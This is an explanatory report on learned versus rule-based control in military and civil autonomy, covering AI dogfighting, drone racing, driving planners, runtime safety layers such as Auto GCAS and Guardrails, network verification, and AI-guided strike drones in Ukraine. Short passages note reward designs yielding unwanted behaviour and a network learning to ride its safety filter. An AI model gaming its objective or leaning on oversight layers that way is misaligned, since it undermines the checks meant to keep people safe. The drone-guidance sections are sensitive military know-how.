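The largest gap was in sensing. Search, an Air Force test pilot, points out that the X-62A still received the opponent's data directly instead of finding the opponent by radar or camera. Such a feed might contain fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors can produce megabits of data per second, with false alarms and dropouts. The tests also involved no jamming, and every opponent shared its position.

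### Air combat in 2026

Part of that gap has since closed. In April 2026, AI agents on the X-62A made 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights, using data from a pod that finds aircraft by their heat (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The target was a T-38, a jet trainer (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). An intercept means flying into a suitable position, which is easier than winning a fight against a pilot who is trying to escape.

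The technology has also moved beyond a single experimental aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 with an added kit that leaves the jet's core software unchanged. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can take over with a switch, so the human is on the loop. By September, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* was describing mock dogfights within visual range as routine.

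The next step is combat beyond visual range, where aircraft must work with uncertain sensor data, manage missiles and coordinate with others. DARPA's outgoing programme manager, James Valpiani, said in July that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in such conditions and whether people could trust it. The Air Force is also testing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed fighters meant to fly alongside crewed ones. Four of them are taking part in their largest evaluation so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*.

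### Drone racing

The most careful comparison of the two designs comes from drone racing, in which a drone must fly through a series of gates in order as fast as it can. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared a learned controller with two optimal-control methods, giving all three the same track and the same simple mathematical model of the drone. It then tested them on that model, on a more realistic one and on a real drone.

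One of the optimal-control methods, trajectory tracking, spends hours before the race computing the fastest possible flight, down to where the drone should be at each instant. During the race it tries to keep to that timetable. Contouring control follows a path without a fixed timetable and trades speed against distance from the path. The learned controller had neither a path nor a timetable. At each step it received the reward

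r = (previous distance to next gate) − (current distance to next gate) − 0.01 × (rate of turning),

with 10 points for finishing and minus 10 for a crash. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful attempts.

| Tested on | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic model | no successful lap | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
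| Real drone | no successful lap | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking produced the fastest laps when its model of the drone was nearly right. But a plan that uses all the available thrust leaves none for corrections, and the real drone crashed immediately after launch. Earlier researchers had made optimal control reliable by limiting the thrust, which let their drone complete every lap but slowed it to 6.12 seconds per lap.

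Song and colleagues then tested whether learning had won because reinforcement learning is better at finding good solutions. They used it to train a controller to follow the same timetable as trajectory tracking, with the same objective function. This controller followed the timetable less closely than optimal control did, and it also failed on the realistic model. Next they used one learning algorithm to train two controllers, one to keep to the timetable and the other to make progress towards the gates. Only the second coped with the realistic model.

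The learned controller's advantage therefore came from the goal it was trained on. If the battery voltage drops and the drone falls behind, a controller following a timed path speeds up to get back on schedule and may cut a corner and hit a gate. A controller rewarded for progress heads for the next gate from wherever it is. Standard optimal control cannot use that reward because it needs a smoother, mathematically better-behaved objective. The team also varied thrust and drag at random during training, which gave the learned controller practice with drones that did not match the model.

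In June 2022 the learned controller, trained for ten minutes on a workstation, beat three champion pilots in time trials in Zurich. The pilots had a week to practise. But the controller received the drone's almost exact position from cameras around the hall, and it reacted with less delay than a person can.

Later results removed much of that advantage. Swift, a drone from the same Zurich laboratory, described in Nature in 2023, carried its own camera and computer. It won 15 of 25 races against the same three pilots, a much narrower margin. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology with a single forward-facing camera won a knockout contest against human pilots in Abu Dhabi, beating three former Drone Champions League world champions. Its neural network, also trained by reinforcement learning, sent commands directly to the motors.

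### Driving

In driving, the early result was the opposite. nuPlan is a benchmark for planners, the software that chooses a self-driving car's path. The company Motional built it from more than a thousand hours of human driving in four cities. Its open-loop test measures how closely a planner's proposed path matches the human driver's. In its closed-loop test, a simulated car follows the planner's path and is scored on collisions, progress, comfort and staying on the road.

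*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner et al., 2023) tested a planner with no learned parts, called PDM-Closed. It generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three sideways offsets from the lane's centre line. It simulates each path for a few seconds, scores it for safety, progress and comfort, and follows the best one. If the simulation of that path still shows a collision within two seconds, the planner brakes.

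PDM-Closed scored 93 out of 100 in the closed-loop test, while the best purely learned planner scored 73. Even a much older formula for following the car in front scored 76. The order reversed in the open-loop test, where PDM-Closed scored 42 and a learned planner scored 86.

The learned planners were trained to imitate recorded human drivers, not by trial and error. Imitation rewards a planner for resembling a person on the recorded route. Once the car drifts slightly off that route, it meets situations that the recordings do not contain, and the errors grow. PDM-Closed chose each path with a score much like the benchmark's own. Although a hand-written controller won on nuPlan, this is consistent with the drone result, because in both cases the controller whose goal was closest to the task won.

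Learned planners have since caught up. PLUTO, published by Cheng and colleagues in 2024, narrowly overtook PDM-Closed, but it relied on a hand-written check to simulate and score its learned proposals. In 2025, *CaRL*, by Jaeger and colleagues, replaced imitation with reinforcement learning, using a simple reward for route completion that was reduced or cut off after infractions. The resulting planner scored 91.3 without the hand-written check.

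High scores on ordinary traffic are weak evidence of how well a planner handles unusual traffic. When Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) added roadworks, crashed cars and jaywalkers to nuPlan scenes, neither the rule-based nor the learned planners could get through them safely. Commercial practice has moved towards combining the two approaches. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, said in December 2025 that learned models generate its cars' paths and a separate onboard layer verifies them.

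### What favours each design

Learned controllers did best where they could train in an accurate simulator, failing thousands of times without doing damage. Flight is well suited to simulation because the equations are known and engineers can vary uncertain values such as drag or battery voltage. Human behavior is harder to simulate. A driving simulator needs pedestrians and drivers who react believably, and a combat simulator needs an enemy who invents tactics. Self-play, in which a controller trains against versions of itself, helps supply that enemy, but only within the rules of the simulated fight.

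A clear score matters just as much. Lap time and gun hits are easy to measure, but to score driving, someone has to weigh safety, progress, comfort and courtesy against each other. A poor score can produce skilful behaviour that nobody wants, such as head-on gun attacks that would endanger both pilots in a real exercise. Poor scores also harm hand-written controllers, as they did in trajectory tracking, but the builders can at least see which goal the controller is following.

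The evidence from nuPlan is less favourable to rules in rare dangerous events than is often claimed. A programmer who did not think of a crashed lorry will leave it out of both the rules and the simulator. Rules have an advantage where a safe default exists, as in driving, where a car that cannot interpret the scene can usually brake. A fighter close to the ground or to another aircraft has no equally simple option.

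The more harm a failure would do, the more evidence a builder needs before relying on either design. A success rate of 85 per cent is good for a racing drone, which is cheap to replace, but unacceptable for an aircraft carrying people. Song and colleagues later flew a more powerful drone for 15 laps without a failure, but a controller that crashed on 18 per cent of laps would have about a one in 20 chance of doing the same. For rarer faults, testers need far more trials than live flying can provide, so they depend on the simulator again or on a separate safeguard.

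None of these contests required the controller to decide whether the other aircraft was an enemy. The dogfighting software was given its opponent as a target, and the drone was given the locations of the gates. Patriot's fatal errors in 2003 happened at that earlier step, when its software and crews mistook friendly aircraft for missiles. A learned controller that outflies a champion is therefore good evidence for using learning to steer, but it doesn't show that a learned system would have identified the Tornado as friendly.

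## Rule-based safety limits tested on an F-16

A learned controller can fly well in every test and still have a rare, undiscovered fault. Engineers can limit the damage by putting a simpler program between the controller and the aircraft, an arrangement called runtime assurance. A pilot or a neural network sends each command to this program, which passes it on, changes it or replaces it according to rules that people wrote and can check.

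The alternative is to test the controller for long enough to show that a dangerous fault is very unlikely. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that this could take hundreds of billions of hours for an autonomous control system. With runtime assurance, engineers concentrate their proof on the second program. If that program keeps the aircraft within its limits whatever command arrives, engineers can trust those limits without proving anything about the neural network. Fighter pilots were flying with a system of this kind years before a learned controller flew the X-62A.

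### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged fighter into the ground. A tight turn can make a pilot faint by draining blood from the brain, and in cloud the inner ear can stop registering a slow roll, so a banked aircraft feels level. According to Air Force figures in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. A warning may not help a pilot who has fainted, since he or she is unconscious for 12 seconds on average and needs another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025).

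Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. Its software uses the aircraft's position, a model of the aircraft's performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the normal force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

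The software waits until the last moment because pilots dive and fly low on purpose. A system that pulled up early would spoil a strafing run and soon lose their trust. A similar system for the Marine Corps' older F/A-18s acts only when the pilot has missed every warning and has no time left to respond. The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) reports that testers spent 16 of the system's 64 flights looking for false alarms over flat desert and mountains. During a recovery, the software can pull up but cannot add power because these F/A-18s have only manual throttles.

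In development tests that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. A researcher whose work helped persuade the Air Force to adopt the system estimated that it would save $65 worth of aircraft for every dollar spent. It entered service in late 2014. According to Air Force Reserve Command, a test pilot and a photographer died in 2001 in the kind of crash it was designed to prevent.

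Sources disagree about how many aircraft the automatic ground collision avoidance system has saved. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, while AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. In 2022 the Air Force counted 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The counts date from different times, but people also disagree about what qualifies as a save.

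Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes the three F-22 cases. In June 2020, a disoriented pilot over Alaska rolled the aircraft to 135 degrees, well past vertical, and the nose kept falling. Auto GCAS took over at 13,520 feet above sea level, and the jet was about 2,600 feet above the ground when the recovery ended. In March 2021, another pilot lost sight of the opponent in a practice dogfight and dived towards the Pacific at about 800 miles per hour. Auto GCAS recovered the jet at 1,730 feet. In the third case, from 2016, the software only sounded an alarm, and the pilot pulled up.

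The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin counts only the first. Nobody can rerun a flight without the software to check whether the aircraft would have crashed. There is much less doubt when the pilot was unconscious, as a student pilot in Arizona was when Auto GCAS rolled the F-16 upright.

Even the lowest count is a good record for a rule-based system that takes control away from a person. Auto GCAS has an easier task than Patriot, which also acted on rules at high speed and whose crews shot down two friendly aircraft. Auto GCAS works from measurements and a map, and doesn't have to identify other objects. An unneeded pull-up usually just spoils a manoeuvre, but a missile fired by mistake can kill a crew. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy, which has lost F/A-18s to ground collisions, was about to fit Auto GCAS to its Super Hornets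 and Growlers.

### From taking over to filtering

Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in control until it takes over completely, which Hobbs and colleagues call a switching design. This suits an emergency but is clumsy for an aircraft that has to operate close to a limit, such as the edge of closed airspace, because control would keep passing between the pilot and the system. A filtering design instead adjusts commands only as much as safety requires.

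To build a filter, engineers first define a safety function h. Its value is positive while the aircraft is inside a limit and negative once it is outside. For a minimum altitude, or floor, it is

h = altitude − floor.

One common kind of filter then restricts how fast h may shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

where α(h) falls to zero as h does. Take α(h) = 0.5h per second and a drone that can set its rate of descent directly. At 40 metres above the floor it may descend at up to 20 metres per second, at 4 metres above the floor at only 2 metres per second, and at the floor not at all. The computer selects the permitted command closest to the one that the pilot or network asked for. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, used a more elaborate filter of this type to keep a simulated aircraft clear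 of another aircraft and of a boundary at the same time.

An aircraft can only turn and pull up so hard, and in a steep dive the filter may command a stronger pull than the wings or the pilot can withstand. Engineers can cap the command, but Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that the formal guarantee is then lost.

### How Guardrails works

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by starting from a backup manoeuvre, such as a pull-up or a level turn, that respects the aircraft's control limits. The system, called Guardrails, keeps simulating what would happen if the aircraft began that manoeuvre immediately. If the simulated aircraft stays inside its limits and ends in a safe condition, the real one can still recover.

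The engineers need a model of the aircraft, the safety function h and a second function, h_b. The second function is zero or positive in states where the backup can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely, for example in level flight above the floor. Let x be the aircraft's present state, φ(θ, x) its predicted state after θ seconds of the backup manoeuvre, and T the number of seconds that the simulation looks ahead. The margin is then

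h_I(x) = min{ h_b(φ(T, x)), min over 0 ≤ θ ≤ T of h(φ(θ, x)) },

and the implicit safe set contains every state with no negative margin:

S = { x : h_I(x) ≥ 0 }.

The first term in the brackets tests where the manoeuvre ends, and the second finds the least safe moment along the way. The set is "implicit" because nobody has to write down its boundary. The computer runs the simulation to check whether a state belongs to the set, which is much easier than mapping all the safe combinations of speed, altitude, angle and turn rate in advance.

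A theorem states that an aircraft in S can always stay in S, for example by flying the backup. From any state in S, the backup keeps the aircraft inside its limits for T seconds and brings it to a condition where the backup can hold it from then on. One second into the manoeuvre, the rest of the path is still safe, so the aircraft is still in S. The theorem assumes that the backup can hold the aircraft in that final condition, which engineers have to establish separately.

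Suppose an aircraft is losing altitude at 150 metres per second above a floor of 300 metres. Its backup is a pull-up with a net upward acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, roughly what remains of a 5 g pull after gravity. Before the aircraft stops descending, it loses

v² / 2a = 150² / (2 × 40) ≈ 281 metres

in 3.75 seconds. If it then flies level, comfortably within the range that the backup can maintain, the lowest point of the pull-up determines the margin.

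| Altitude when the pull-up starts | Height above the floor | Lowest point | Margin h_I | Backup's share λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 700 m | 719 m | 419 m | under 0.001 |
| 700 m | 400 m | 419 m | 119 m | 0.09 |
| 590 m | 290 m | 309 m | 9 m | 0.84 |
| 581 m | 281 m | 300 m | 0 m | 1 |

At 590 metres the aircraft is 290 metres above the floor but has only about 9 metres to spare. It falls from 700 metres to 590 in less than three-quarters of a second. A filter that used only the current altitude would react too late.

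The last column shows how Guardrails uses the margin. It mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command,

λ = e^(−β × max(0, h_I)).

When λ is 0, the pilot's command passes unchanged, and when λ is 1, the backup has taken over. The constant β sets how abruptly control shifts between them. The table uses an arbitrary β of 0.02 per metre.

By a second theorem, the mixed command also keeps the aircraft in S. At the edge of S, λ equals 1, so the aircraft follows only the backup command, which cannot take it outside. The theorem holds even if the pilot's commands are clumsy or hostile, as long as they don't jump abruptly with small changes in the aircraft's state, so the same layer could in principle supervise a neural network whose inner workings nobody understands.

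### The flights

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A, the modified F-16 from the dogfighting programme, at Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024. They completed 14 test points in five flights. The pilot tried to break the limits.

For these flights, the backup was a level 180-degree turn instead of the pull-up in the example. One manoeuvre could then serve for both kinds of limit, because it turns the aircraft away from a boundary and holds its altitude. It also takes a lot of room. The radius of a level turn is

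V² / (g × tan φ),

where V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ here is the bank angle. At 200 metres per second and a 60-degree bank, this comes to about 2.4 kilometres. The aircraft must start turning long before it reaches the boundary.

In the altitude test, the engineers set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then to descend through the floor. The jet stayed within both limits, and λ never reached 1, so the pilot always had some control. When the pilot flew away from a limit, λ fell quickly and the pilot regained full control.

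The boundary test was harder because Guardrails had to coordinate the roll and the pull. The pilot flew straight at a geofence, an invisible line, and Guardrails banked the jet until it was flying parallel to the line. The pilot then tried to roll across it for about 25 seconds, but the commands had little effect because λ was close to 1.

The last tests combined the geofence, the altitude floor and a limit of 4 g. In one, the pilot turned hard at the geofence a second time with the nose down, reached the floor at the same moment and pulled back sharply. Guardrails let the jet climb but limited how hard it could pull up. In another test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break all three limits over ten minutes. The geofence and the floor held every time.

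The g limit held less strictly, with the measured force exceeding it by fractions of a g. For this limit, Guardrails capped the command instead of using the safe set, on the assumption that the aircraft would follow smoothly. The real control system was more complicated than the model and overshot. Singletary and colleagues still report complete success on their test points, which is fair if the aim was to stop a dangerous pull, but not if the aircraft must never exceed the limit.

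The overshoots were small, but the same kind of error could affect the other limits. The theorems hold for a model in which the jet is a point, there is no wind, and the nose points exactly in the direction of flight. In the example above, an unmodelled half-second delay before the pull-up would lose 75 metres of altitude. An aircraft that started from 590 metres would end up 66 metres below the floor, despite a positive calculated margin. Engineers can add extra margin for such errors, but the layer will then interfere sooner. Guardrails already interfered fairly far from the floor.

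A filter can enforce only the limits written into it. During some tests the jet lost speed rapidly, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on its pitch and on the angle at which its wings meet the air.

A human pilot gave the commands in these flights, though AI agents have flown the same jet in other tests, including the intercepts described in *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI Controlled Fighter Intercept* (Bailey, 2026). The theorems apply to either kind of pilot, so the results are encouraging for AI agents too, but a network may push against the limits in ways a person would not. Even with a human pilot, the jet bobbed up and down near the floor as λ rose and fell and control shifted between pilot and backup. A network that sends 50 commands a second might make this bobbing worse. A network trained with the filter on might also learn to rely on it and fly at the limit all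 the time, because the filter prevents the crash.

Hobbs and colleagues analysed the hazards of a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network steers a wingman into formation beside a crewed aircraft while a filter prevents collisions. In addition to the filter and a proof about it, they wanted two safeguards. Safety trips would switch off the experimental software if the aircraft left a restricted range of conditions, and a safety pilot on board could take over at any time.

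### Checking the network itself

Engineers can also try to prove that the learned part is safe. Much of the research on this uses ACAS Xu, a system that tells an uncrewed aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its developers calculated the best advice for a vast number of encounters in advance and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes, which is large for an aircraft's onboard computer. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network of a few megabytes to imitate the table.

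The version researchers usually study consists of 45 networks, each with 300 artificial neurons. Each network takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

Formal verification means proving that software meets a written requirement for every permitted input. One requirement for ACAS Xu is that if the other aircraft is near, straight ahead and approaching, the network must never output that no turn is needed. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several such requirements for every input in a stated range, which testing cannot do. They also found inputs that broke other requirements.

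Each neuron in these networks either outputs zero or passes its input on, so 300 neurons have up to 2^300 combinations of states. A verification tool can rule out most of these in large groups, but Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves every such problem quickly. Tools have still improved a great deal. In the annual verification competition VNN-COMP, the best ones have solved nearly all the standard ACAS Xu problems within about two minutes each. They can also handle image-recognition networks with millions of parameters, but usually only to check a narrow property, such as whether the label stays the same when each pixel in one picture changes by a tiny amount.

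A proof about single answers doesn't show that the aircraft will avoid a collision, because an encounter involves a series of them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, analysed complete encounters and found collisions even when they assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight. Rounding can also undermine a proof. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that fooled verified networks, because the computer running the network doesn't calculate exactly as the proof assumes. Lockheed's dogfighting team had a similar problem when tiny differences between graphics chips turned wins into losses.

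Runtime assurance is easier to maintain than a proof about the network itself, which engineers have to repeat whenever they retrain the network. The proof for Guardrails doesn't depend on which network is giving the commands. This would have saved a great deal of work on the X-62A, where engineers sometimes changed the software overnight. But the layer needs a backup that works. If two aircraft are already so close that no turn will separate them, S can't help, and safety depends on whether the earlier advice was good. The layer also doesn't make a network fly better, so a network that kept flying straight at the geofence would still be useless even though the layer kept the aircraft safe.

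### Cheaper proofs for conventional code

Guardrails' theorems are about equations, and a programmer could still make a mistake when turning those equations into code. Formal verification can find such mistakes too, but it has taken a great deal of work. Verifying the kernel of the seL4 operating system, the core part that controls the rest, took 20 person-years.

Language models can reduce that cost by writing proofs that a separate program checks step by step, so nobody has to trust the model. This is a good use for a learned system in safety work, because if the model makes a mistake, the proof fails the check and no faulty software reaches an aircraft.

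This method applies to a rule-based safety layer because the layer is conventional code. If proofs become easy to produce, it makes more sense to keep the layer conventional and leave the learning to the controller above it. But a proof covers only the written requirement, so a flight program could be provably free of memory errors and still enforce the wrong altitude floor. Someone must first write the requirement correctly, which for an aircraft includes a sound model of how it flies.

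### What cannot be written as a formula

An altitude floor is easy to specify because instruments measure altitude. A geofence is also easy to specify because it is a line on a map, and the aircraft's distance from it is simple geometry. There is no comparable formula for identifying a school, because whether a building is a school depends on what people do there, and a camera records only shapes and colours. A programmer could list features such as a playground, a flat roof and a wide gate, but some schools have none of these and some barracks have all of them. The developers of Patriot faced the same problem when they described enemy missiles by their flight profile, which a descending Tornado jet also matched.

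Mishra and Palanisamy (2023), in *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility*, think it is close to impossible in practice to write rules that perceive and understand varied, changing scenes. They are probably right about perception, because no equations describe what a school looks like. But their claim that rule-based approaches cannot generalise at all is too strong. Guardrails handles combinations of speed, altitude and heading that nobody listed in advance, because the equations of motion cover them.

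Engineers could let a learned image model supply the missing number. The safety function might then be

h = 0.01 − p,

where p is the model's estimate of the probability that the building is a school, so an attack is allowed only if p is 1 per cent or less. The filter would enforce this exactly, and a proof could confirm that it did. However, the proof would be about p and not about the building. If the model gave a real school a p of 0.001, as models that recognise targets sometimes make such errors, the attack would be within the limit. The layer was trustworthy because people could check everything in it, and now it would contain the very part they cannot check.

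A weapon often has a simpler backup than an aircraft, since it can hold fire, but it lacks a reliable function h to determine when it should. The closest substitute is a list of protected places. If someone enters a school's coordinates, a filter can reject any aim point within, say, 500 metres, using the same geometry as a geofence. This protects the school even if the image model is wrong. However, the filter doesn't protect a school missing from the list, and if a school has moved, it will keep protecting the old site.

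## Drones in Ukraine that recognise and follow targets

Image models already guide armed drones in Ukraine. In most of these drones, a pilot picks the target and the software keeps the drone pointed at it after the radio link fails, which is easier than telling a school from a barracks. In some newer drones, the software also picks the target.

### Why the radio link fails

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap aircraft whose pilot steers by live video from its camera. The Christian Science Monitor notes that manufacturers first made such drones for hobbyists to race. The Russian and Ukrainian armies now load them with explosives and fly them into vehicles and trenches. The pilot depends on two radio signals, one carrying video from the drone and the other carrying commands to it.

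A jammer broadcasts strong noise on the same frequencies. Near the target it has a large advantage, because radio power falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 200 metres away, the noise reaches the drone

(10,000 / 200)² = 2,500

times as strongly as the commands.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), conducted dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers for *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025). Russian units place portable jammers with a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment and use larger ones to cover whole areas. Hills and buildings can also block a drone's radio signal, and Ukrainian jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones.

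At 30 metres per second, a drone takes about eight seconds to cross the last 250 metres. If it loses its link at the start of that stretch, it may still hit a parked howitzer by flying straight on, but a lorry travelling at 64 kilometres per hour moves almost 150 metres in that time. Even a working link can be too slow. Bondar's interviewees described delays of two to three seconds, during which the same lorry moves 36 to 53 metres.

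Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme for defence start-ups, expected the loss of connection between pilots and drones to become widespread. In July 2024 he told Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessWorld, that developers were already planning for a front line with no such connection.

A drone can also resist jamming without autonomy by trailing a fibre-optic cable. Radio noise cannot affect the cable, so the pilot keeps control until impact. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, both armies had trouble with learned guidance in 2024 and early 2025 and expanded their use of fibre-optic drones instead. However, a cable adds weight, can snag and limits the drone's range, whereas guidance software needs only a small computer.

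### From the pilot's choice to the impact

VGI-9 is one of the most widely used guidance systems in Bondar's study. The pilot enters a PIN code, launches the drone and flies it towards the target area, while the screen shows the signal strength relative to the noise. If jamming starts, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone has passed through the jammed area. The pilot then searches for a target, confirms it by eye and locks on. After that, the drone flies itself into the selected point. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the aim slightly, for instance towards the thinner armour on a tank.

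The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a similar module. The pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around the target. One algorithm tracks the target and another flies the drone, while a separate neural network keeps redrawing the target's edges.

Following an object is easier than recognising it. A basic tracker stores the patch of pixels that the pilot selected and looks for the closest match in each new video frame. It would follow a tractor as readily as a tank. A vehicle's appearance changes as it turns and fills more of the picture, so a neural network that has learned the outlines of vehicles helps the tracker keep hold of it. Steering software then converts the target's position in the picture into a command. In its simplest form,

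rate of turn = k × (target's position − centre of the picture),

where k is a constant that engineers tune. This is the proportional part of the PID controllers that older dogfighting software used.

| Step | Usual design |
|---|---|
| Finding and choosing the target | Person |
| Holding course through jamming | Rules |
| Following the target from frame to frame | Learned model, often combined with a hand-written tracker |
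| Steering and stabilising the drone | Mostly rules |
| Correcting the aim after lock-on | Person, while the link works |

Developers publish little of their code, so the entries for tracking and steering describe common practice and may not fit every product.

Some systems also help find targets. The Ukrainian company ZIR makes a module that detects infantry, cars, minivans, lorries, artillery and tanks by itself. It locks on from one kilometre away and can fly a drone up to three kilometres without a link to the pilot. A pilot who approves one of its detections still selects the target, but is less likely to consider a vehicle that the module has missed.

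### Where the 80 per cent comes from

Guidance is widely said to raise an FPV drone's success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The figures come from Bondar's study, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported them. They compare drones that need constant manual control with drones that have autonomous navigation, which for FPV drones mainly means guidance over the last stretch. Bondar relied on several interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies, who agreed that the figures were correct, and didn't measure either rate. Companies that sell guidance systems have an obvious interest in a high figure.

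The 80 per cent figure predates the study. Makarchuk predicted it in July 2024 for drones that developers still hoped to build.

| Estimate | Pilot flies all the way | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Makarchuk, July 2024 | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80%, as a forecast |
| Bondar's main comparison, March 2025 | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Front-line operators in Bondar's study | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | No figure |

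The forecast may have come true in the eight months between the two accounts, or Bondar's interviewees may have repeated a number already in circulation. The baseline is also uncertain, because Makarchuk reported for most units the rate that Bondar's operators reported only for the best pilots. Worsening jamming or different ways of counting failed missions could explain the difference.

The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Bondar concludes that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits a baseline of 20 per cent. From a baseline of 10 per cent, the improvement would be seven- or eightfold. A skilled pilot who already hits half the time would hit only about one and a half times as often. Bondar also writes that one or two guided drones can do the work of eight or nine. This may not be separate evidence, because a success rate of 12 per cent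 implies about eight drones per hit and a rate of 75 per cent implies between one and two.

The hit rate for guided drones also depends on which drones it counts. According to Euromaidan Press's summary of a *Forbes* report, jamming brings down half or more of FPV drones before they reach the target. If half are lost before lock-on and 80 per cent of the rest hit, only 40 per cent of launches succeed. "Hit" is also a loose term, since Bondar's interviewees expected a drone to land within a "reasonable radius", which may disable a tank without destroying it.

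Reports from the front vary. The commander of a Ukrainian National Guard drone unit told Forbes that field tests had given mixed results. Russia's Lancet-3 attack drones reportedly had glitches in their automatic lock-on. But a Ukrainian pilot told Reuters in November 2025 that only AI guidance had made it possible to hit a target 20 kilometres away, apparently a Russian tank.

Guidance very probably helps a great deal when jamming cuts the link close to a moving target, because an unguided drone can then do little more than fly straight. The 70 to 80 per cent figure is still an informed guess. A proper test would randomly assign guided and unguided drones to similar targets under similar jamming and count every launch.

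### Civilian parts and military work

Much of the hardware is ordinary commercial electronics. Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and machine vision, costs a few hundred dollars. It processes images on the Vector reconnaissance drones that the company Quantum Systems supplies to Ukraine, and investigators have also found it in Russian drones. The Fourth Law's complete module, with camera, circuit board and software, costs about $50 to $100. Ukrainian engineers build on open-source vision software and existing image models, and ZIR uses ArduPilot, a free autopilot program. Skydio, an American manufacturer, first developed its tracking software for consumer drones that filmed athletes.

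These parts do not come already trained to recognise a Russian howitzer from above. In 2022, the Avengers team in Ukraine's Ministry of Defence began labelling footage from roadside cameras and training models to spot Russian vehicles. When Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, vehicles stopped moving freely along the roads and the models became much less useful. The team had to start again with drone footage, in which the angles, resolutions and object sizes were different. To deal with this distribution shift, they labelled a great deal of footage by hand.

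Avengers then built a large standard data set and a separate test set that includes tanks in bushes, under camouflage and behind anti-drone nets. A drone maker can ask for footage that matches its camera and flying height and train a small model on it inside the ministry's protected system. Bondar reports that several such small models were more accurate on drone footage than one general model, and they also run on cheap chips.

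Night operations need more training data because heat images look different from colour photographs. Skydio trains its models on both. Its infrared camera can also help an operator judge whether a vehicle was recently running or has been abandoned.

Developers also have to test under real jamming. Skydio's older X2 drone, designed to American military requirements from the early 2010s and with fixed radio frequencies, did badly in Ukraine. Skydio staff visited the country more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement. Before Ukrainian forces took Shield AI's V-BAT reconnaissance aircraft on a mission, the American company had to show that it could fly with seven powerful jammers running.

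Bondar's study is inconsistent about decoys. It says recognition software can see through decoys and camouflage that fool people, but also lists inflatable tanks and false artillery among the things that confuse both software and people. The second description is safer to rely on, because even if a model learns to spot a decoy it has seen many times, the enemy can then build a different one, and developers have to keep retraining the model.

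### What is in use

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million it produced that year. By 2026, target recognition and navigation aids had become routine, according to Bondar and Matt Mande in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. They also conclude that nobody has fielded a drone with complete onboard autonomy, meaning one that can receive a goal, plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find and identify the target and choose how to strike it.

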